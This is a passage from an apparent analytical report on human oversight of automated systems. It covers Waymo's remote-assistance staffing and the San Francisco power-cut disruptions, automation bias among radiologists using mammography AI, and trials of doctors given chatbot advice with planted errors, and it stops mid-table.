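Markey's report treats these delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving unsafe. A car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time, so the concern is reasonable for remote driving, but a quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice. A shortage of available staff caused the harmful delays in San Francisco, which lasted minutes.

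Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for roughly 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Averaged over the week, each assistant covered about 34 rides an hour, so if every ride produced one request, each would receive one about every 106 seconds. Their actual workload is not public, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff intervene. Waymo also has not said how many assistants were on duty on the night of the power cut.

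About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Markey objects to this, but California accepts foreign licences. Waymo says its US staff handle all the most complex cases. It also says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed industry best practice. Waymo says the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance. None of those shows whether there are enough staff for a surge.

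### How a queue stops hundreds of cars

An example with invented numbers shows how staff with plenty of spare time can fall far behind. Twenty people are on duty and each takes half a minute to answer a question, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send 20 questions a minute, and almost every car gets an answer immediately. Then the power fails in a district with 400 cars. Each drives for 8 minutes on average before it reaches a junction where it needs an answer, which adds 50 questions a minute. Staff now receive 70 a minute and answer 40, so the queue at first grows by 30 a minute.

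It eventually stops growing, but only because a car that is waiting does not reach another junction. Suppose staff answer questions in order and the rest of the fleet still needs 20 answers a minute. The 400 cars share the other 20, and the wait settles at

W = N/C − D

where *N* is the number of cars in the dark district, *C* is the number of answers per minute left for them, and *D* is how many minutes a car drives between questions. Here W = 400/20 − 8 = 12 minutes. Each car drives for 8 minutes and then stands for 12, so at any moment about 240 of the 400 are stationary. Cars in other cities wait 12 minutes too if they share the same staff.

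| Change | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | 240 of 400 |
| 30 staff instead of 20 | 2 min | 80 of 400 |
| Cars ask half as often | 4 min | 80 of 400 |
| Half the cars leave the district | 2 min | 40 of 200 |
| Cars ask a third as often | Almost none | Almost none |

Real streets are worse than this because a stopped car delays the traffic behind it. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

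Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce how often its cars request help from staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. An internal alert warns the company when requests about dark signals surge, so that it can act sooner. The example suggests that both measures should work well. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks at junctions that are more chaotic than usual. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, though Waymo has not said how many of those crossings staff had confirmed, or how often staff told a car to wait.

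### Firefighters, dispatchers and passengers

When remote staff could not move the cars, people who had never agreed to supervise them had to deal with them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, gives the fullest account. It lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars from the road.

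Three incidents directly hindered the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews through.
- A stationary Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. The city had sent the company a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

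The first of these happened well before 5 p.m., when by Waymo's account its cars were having no notable trouble.

A firefighter who needs to move a stopped Waymo first tries hand signals. If the car does not respond, the firefighter talks to Waymo's remote staff through an exterior speaker and microphone. If the staff cannot move the car either, they can release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away. The last two steps require someone at Waymo to be free. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening, for 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The power cut had therefore created a second queue, which the mayor bypassed by contacting the company's executives himself.

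During the power cut, emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department took 58% more, though the large majority of the calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. Crews moved at least four Waymos, while the company knew of only two. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency director said that crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport in seven of the incidents and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

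When the CPUC asked whether anyone was inside the stopped cars, Waymo answered only with its general policy. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they judge that best. If the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, support staff contact the rider. CPUC staff later asked for more detail about rider safety during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May 2026, according to CPUC (2026).

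### What regulators have required since

Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety issue that its current rule-making needed to address. The city disagreed and asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, test them in joint exercises and share data on where and how long their cars stop. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable in San Francisco, where an earthquake could cut the power, start fires and block streets at once.

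California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Police can report a company for a car's traffic violations, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, roads or hours without suspending its permit.

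The 30-second rule, in force since July 2026, would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold. But an answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. Under the new reporting rule, companies must report a stop in a traffic lane only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. At most about 64 of the 1,593 stops in December would have counted. The reports would leave out the long waits that ended when staff answered.

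The cars have caused further disruption since Waymo's changes. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymos on the Fourth of July, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November 2026 when several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A software update for power cuts does not help with floods or holiday crowds, but enough spare staff and a readiness to withdraw cars early would help with all three.

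The DMV also barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, after three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and that Waymo has restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Waymo may still test on California's freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

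### School buses and a wrong answer from remote staff

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses, with school officials counting 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for the software fault, which it said it had corrected in every affected car by 17 November. The filing reported no collisions.

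The correction was evidently incomplete. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the correction. The incident rate may still have fallen, because the period after the correction was probably longer and the fleet was growing. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

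In at least one case, remote staff contributed to the mistake. The NTSB found that a Waymo passed a bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This reverses the usual roles, since the person gives the advice and the software is supposed to reject it when it is wrong. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but this case shows that the safeguard can fail. Markey's report suggests that the assistant may have had no US licence or seen outdated images, but it has no evidence for either. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

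### Do driverless cars crash less?

Waymo's case for its cars rests on crash rates. In a February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo said that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Comparing drivers in the same areas is much fairer than Tesla's comparison, which mixes motorway and city miles. But Waymo produced the figure itself, and its letter does not give the number of crashes or explain how it estimated the human rate.

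The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figure suggests that Waymos are safer than typical traffic but is weaker evidence of how they compare with a sober driver in a new car. Still, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if it had overestimated the human rate tenfold, which seems unlikely.

Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, which is one or two deaths per 127 million miles. Even a fleet no safer than average could have none over that distance by luck. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and has probably driven more miles since February than its claim covers, so an updated figure would be much more informative.

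The California State Assembly's paper counts 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths in federal crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. These totals cannot be used to calculate Waymo's crash rate because they combine all companies and come without mileage, the same weakness as in the federal reports on partial automation.

Other robotaxi companies provide little data to compare with Waymo's. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million miles with no crash that was its fault, but this is a different measure from Waymo's and covers about a seventy-fifth of the distance. Tesla's letter gives no crash rate. Motional typically has a supervisor in the car, so its record would reflect that person's interventions as well as the software. A supervisor in the car can also drive through a junction where the traffic lights are out without waiting for an answer from remote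 staff, but has to stay alert on trips where nothing usually happens.

Crash rates also leave out much of the harm seen in San Francisco. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's crash rate would have been the same even if a patient had died waiting for the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

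## Breast cancer screening and the effect of wrong AI suggestions on radiologists

The Waymo that drove past a stopped school bus had relied on wrong information from a person. In breast screening, the software advises a radiologist, who is supposed to reject the advice when it is wrong. Two well-known results on how well radiologists work with AI seem to conflict. In a laboratory experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as coming from an AI was right, and 20% when it was wrong. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those without it.

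### How radiologists read a mammogram

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles. Radiologists look for masses, distorted tissue, specks of calcium and unusually dense areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study from 2025, describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and no sign of cancer in most of them.

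European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram independently and a consensus discussion settles difficult cases. The programme then either clears the woman until her next screening or recalls her for more tests. If those tests find no cancer, the recall was a false positive. A cancer diagnosed between two screenings is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are new and grow fast, while others were visible on the earlier mammogram but the radiologists missed them.

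Many radiologists record their judgement as a BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) category, which largely determines what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis. Category 1 means nothing to report and category 2 means a harmless finding, and women in both go back to routine screening. Category 3 means a probably harmless finding, and these women usually return early for another image. Category 4 means a suspicious finding and category 5 means one that is very likely cancer, and women in both usually have a biopsy.

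### An experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
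|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct, but it helped a lot when they were wrong. Even then, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a rating, which in a clinic could mean an unnecessary biopsy.

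These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI misleads radiologists at work. The experiment used no AI, and the researchers chose the errors themselves rather than taking them from a real system, whose users might learn to recognise its typical mistakes. No patient depended on the answer, and no colleague read the same images afterwards. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so the radiologists might have got some of the ratings wrong anyway. It also counted confusing category 1 with category 2 as an error, though this would not change a patient's care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats such simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof.

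The error rate is harder to interpret. The AI gave wrong advice on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, far more than a usable product would, so the average result looks worse than it would be in practice. But so many errors should have made the readers suspicious. The flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who has seen a system be right for months may catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

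### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The AI-supported procedure worked like this:

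1. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to switch them on only at the end of their own reading.
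4. For roughly the top 1% of scores, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.
5. A radiologist always made the final decision and could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

The table also includes the trial's final results, on interval cancers, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

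| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
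| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose and workload fell in Denmark's national programme and in a German study of 463,094 women, although neither assigned women at random.

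Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but the difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

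Finding more cancers also helps only if they would have harmed someone. Some grow so slowly that treatment does more damage than the disease, and finding these is called overdiagnosis. The results are fairly reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the control group. But Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used only one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Because 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, it can't show how Dratsch's inexperienced readers would have done.

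### Why a biased reader can still find more cancers

A newer experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, measured what happens when a real commercial system misses a cancer. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, July 2026).

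Eye tracking showed that with AI the readers fixed their gaze on the images in those cases slightly less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences seem much too small to explain the whole drop. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it.

The team accuracy formula, *T* = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*, shows how such a strong bias can go unnoticed in a programme with excellent results. For women with cancer, *T* is the programme's sensitivity and *a* is the share of cancers that the AI flags. Radiologists recall a share *r* of the flagged cancers and find a share *c* of those the AI missed. Suppose the AI misses 150 of every 1,000 cancers (an invented figure) and working with it lowers *c* from 0.71 to 0.39, as in Nottingham. The bottom row of the table contains MASAI's real sensitivities,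 and the other numbers follow from these assumptions.

| | Cancers | Found by standard reading | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the cancer | 850 | 631 | 746 |
| AI misses the cancer | 150 | 107 | 59 |
| All | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

Here *r* is 0.878, and T = 0.85 × 0.878 + 0.15 × 0.39 = 0.805. The AI leads to a diagnosis for 115 women whose cancer standard reading would have missed, but 48 women do not get the diagnosis that standard reading would have given them. MASAI's totals are consistent with this much automation bias and also with none, because overall sensitivity combines the first two rows.

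The same arithmetic explains much of the gap between the laboratory and trial results. For the inexperienced readers in the Dratsch experiment, the calculated team accuracy is 62% when 30% of the suggestions are wrong and 77% when 5% are. In both calculations, the readers' accuracy when the suggestion is wrong (*c*) is 0.198.

The AI's false alarms seem to mislead screening radiologists less than the cancers it misses. In MASAI, the AI gave 3,800 mammograms the top score, but screening found no cancer in at least nine in ten of those women. Radiologists evidently learned to expect this, because they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. In the Nottingham experiment, readers even did better with the AI than without it on mammograms where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them instead of 21%.

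Inexperienced readers may be more vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them, while the very experienced readers' rate did not change. Each group was small, so the result is only suggestive.

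MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk score to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", intended to make them slower to recall women with low scores and slower to dismiss findings in women with high ones. That makes sense on average, and it probably helped keep false positives down. The risk is to women whose cancer gets a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The remaining 13% or so would have gone to a single radiologist with a score indicating lower risk. A newer version has cut that share to 6.5%.

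### Do scores, heatmaps and explanations help?

After their experiment, the Dratsch team suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is. A case from Nottingham shows how this might help. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI, which had marked places on the same images with scores of 35% and 10%. The readers may have inferred from the low scores that the marks were weak. But a low score can be just as reassuring when it is wrong, and the experiment did not test the scores separately from the marks.

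Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test of them led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with its suggested categories, then with both categories and heatmaps, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the categories by one step. When the radiologists saw a wrong category before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and in 17.8% with one.

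That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to real errors. The heatmap round came last, when the readers already knew the task and had seen every image twice. More importantly, the researchers altered the category but presumably not the heatmap, so a reader could notice that the two did not match. When a real system makes a mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both, so they may well agree. The mock system in the Dratsch experiment also displayed a heatmap, and readers still followed its wrong suggestions.

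Written explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone. The others received output from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

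| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The gain more likely came from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily, and partly from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The result for the ranked list is more worrying, because the radiologists mostly settled on the top answer even when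 it was wrong, although doctors make such lists themselves to keep an open mind.

In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) also find that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation can help a radiologist catch an error only if it contains something the radiologist can check against the image.

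### Reading first or seeing the AI first

In the Milan experiment, having radiologists decide before they saw the AI's answer made very little difference to how often wrong suggestions misled them. The experiment showed the AI's category before the reader's own decision in half of the altered cases and after it in the other half. Readers followed the wrong category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it after deciding. With heatmaps, the figures were 17.8% and 17.2%.

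The second figure is more worrying because a reader who abandons a correct answer has certainly been misled, while one who sees the wrong advice first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake unaided. It also suggests that reading the images before seeing the advice protects much less than one would hope. Pesapane's team still recommends doing so and keeping a written record of the first impression. A hospital could at least use that record to see how often the AI changes its radiologists' minds, and in which direction.

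In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read each mammogram before seeing the AI's output, then gave their reasons for any changes. They said they sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, and greater confidence is not an improvement when it comes without new evidence from the image.

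In MASAI, radiologists saw the software's risk score from the start but its marks only at the end. The trial's good results therefore don't show that reading the images before seeing any AI output works, because every radiologist already knew whether the software had rated the woman high or low risk.

Telling radiologists where the advice comes from may do more to help them correct its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already annotated. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the annotations, compared with 13.6% when they did not. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were also about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a radiologist.

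Most of that extra scrutiny went to false alarms. It is easier to dismiss a box around a harmless spot than to find an unmarked tumour. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings.

### Correct advice that radiologists ignore

Scepticism towards AI can also lead radiologists to dismiss correct suggestions. In the Sossavi experiment, radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human colleague had marked. Most of the dismissed cancers appeared as small masses or subtle differences between the breasts.

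The best evidence from real screening is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women alongside two radiologists. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that for every 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI, the radiologists recalled 46 women, about 10 of whom had cancer. For every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist, they recalled 142 women, about 5 of whom had cancer.

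The radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too little. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, who led the study, and her colleagues suggest that the AI may instead flag signs that are less obvious to the human eye, so radiologists discussing the case find nothing convincing to act on. The number of the other 954 women who had cancer will become clearer only when the researchers have counted the interval cancers.

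Radiologists' reliance on AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. In MASAI, screening with AI found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think this increase may reflect growing trust. But rising agreement can mean either that people have learned when the software is right or that they have stopped checking. To tell these apart, a hospital would have to track *c* as well as the rate of agreement.

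### Letting AI clear scans without a radiologist

Some researchers think radiologists need not read every scan. Fredrik Strand, senior author of ScreenTrustCAD's first results, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Many programmes are short of radiologists, and nearly all the mammograms radiologists read are normal. The bias experiments arguably strengthen the case, because if a radiologist almost always accepts a low score from the AI, reading the scan takes time and catches few of the AI's mistakes.

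Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues propose letting the AI decide on scans where it is certain and sending the rest to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans where the AI was uncertain, so this approach does not just give them the cases they read best.

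Supporters also point out that the AI is very rarely wrong when it clears a scan, which is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare. In a study of 26,693 screening mammograms described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 99.8% to 99.9% of the AI's negative results were correct. But about 7 in 1,000 women in MASAI's standard group had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next one, so a system that cleared every woman in that group would have been right more than 99% of the time. To judge the AI, a programme would have to compare its one or two missed cancers per 1,000 cleared women with what radiologists miss on the same scans.

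Opponents object that nobody would be left to catch those misses. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined this with eye images, using software to clear some patients so that an ophthalmologist saw only the rest. Sensitivity fell for two of the three diseases. Making the software more cautious sent many more images to the ophthalmologist, but recovered only part of the lost sensitivity for diabetic eye disease and very little for macular degeneration.

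A threshold that is safe on old scans may also be wrong for new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset its thresholds because the new data differed so much from the old scans. If the software had been clearing women by itself, such a shift could have gone unnoticed for months.

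MASAI can't settle the argument, because a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest scores. It does show a practical problem with relying on software that analyses only the images, because 169 of the 1,110 women recalled in the AI group were recalled for symptoms they had reported. A programme could automatically send women with symptoms to a radiologist. Radiologists would also need to read a random sample of the scans that the software had cleared. Otherwise, staff would discover missed cancers only when the women returned, up to two years later.

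## Trials of doctors who consult a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

A radiologist can check an AI's mark against the image beneath it, but a doctor who consults a chatbot about a case has to check its fluent reply against memory, a reference book or the patient. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues planted errors in chatbot text to see how much the errors would mislead doctors who had taken a course on AI.

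### Planted errors in three of six cases

The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult their normal reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered, and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22. According to the trial registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

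Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) sets out the marking scheme, which gives points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the doctor's top diagnosis and the next steps. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
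|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong answer. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group scored about 62% on those cases on both measures, and the average loss of 14 points over six cases was a loss of 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the doctors who never looked at the advice, those who read it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

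The two groups differed only in the planted errors, so the trial isolates the effect of those errors. A simple comparison of doctors who follow AI with doctors who don't would mix that effect with differences in skill and case difficulty. Reading the advice was optional, so the result also reflects the choice doctors make at work about whether to consult a chatbot.

But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that they may not have. Its AI-trained doctors scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. Doctors in the later trial scored 62%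 on cases with wrong advice, which is above the 42.6% scored without AI, but the comparison is rough because the cases and marking may have differed.

The chatbot also made errors far more often than a usable product would, as did the AI in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The raw scores imply that doctors lost 23 points on each case where the advice was flawed. If the advice were flawed in one case in ten and that loss stayed the same, their average score would fall by only about 2 points.

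### Is it automation bias or just bad information?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic error, object that Qazi's result resembles a long-known effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident guess can also mislead a doctor. To show that doctors defer to a machine in particular, a trial would have to give another group the same wrong text under a colleague's name. The breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues made roughly that comparison, and its radiologists were more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule a human.

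A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was talking. In the other 120, it ran unseen in the background.

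When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see it. Most of the agreement that looks like deference would therefore have happened anyway, because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the model. After adjustment, the gap was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37 points, so it may be due to chance.

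Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the right response to AI advice depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate, and on whether they make different errors. These two distinctions produce four zones. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Their errors differ | Their errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor more accurate | A rheumatologist treats a rare disease every week. The chatbot knows less about it but sometimes lists a drug interaction she has forgotten. She should decide first and use it as a checklist. | A skilled dermatologist and a weaker chatbot both mistake one rash for another. The chatbot adds little, and its agreement is falsely reassuring. |
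| AI more accurate | A family doctor asks about an odd blood result. The chatbot knows the specialist literature, but the doctor knows that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. Each disagreement is worth investigating. | Neither knows about the patient's recent trip abroad. Reviewing the chatbot's answer won't help, but another question to the patient might. |

The Qazi trial can't show which of these zones its doctors fall into, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and nobody measured the doctors' unaided accuracy. A study that could show this would need to record each doctor's own answer, the AI's real answer and the doctor's final decision.

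### Counting what right and wrong advice did

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected all three. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA and could change their own answers. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it replies. The table is derived from the study's published counts.

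| | Decisions | Doctor alone right | Doctor with CORA right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 | 577 |
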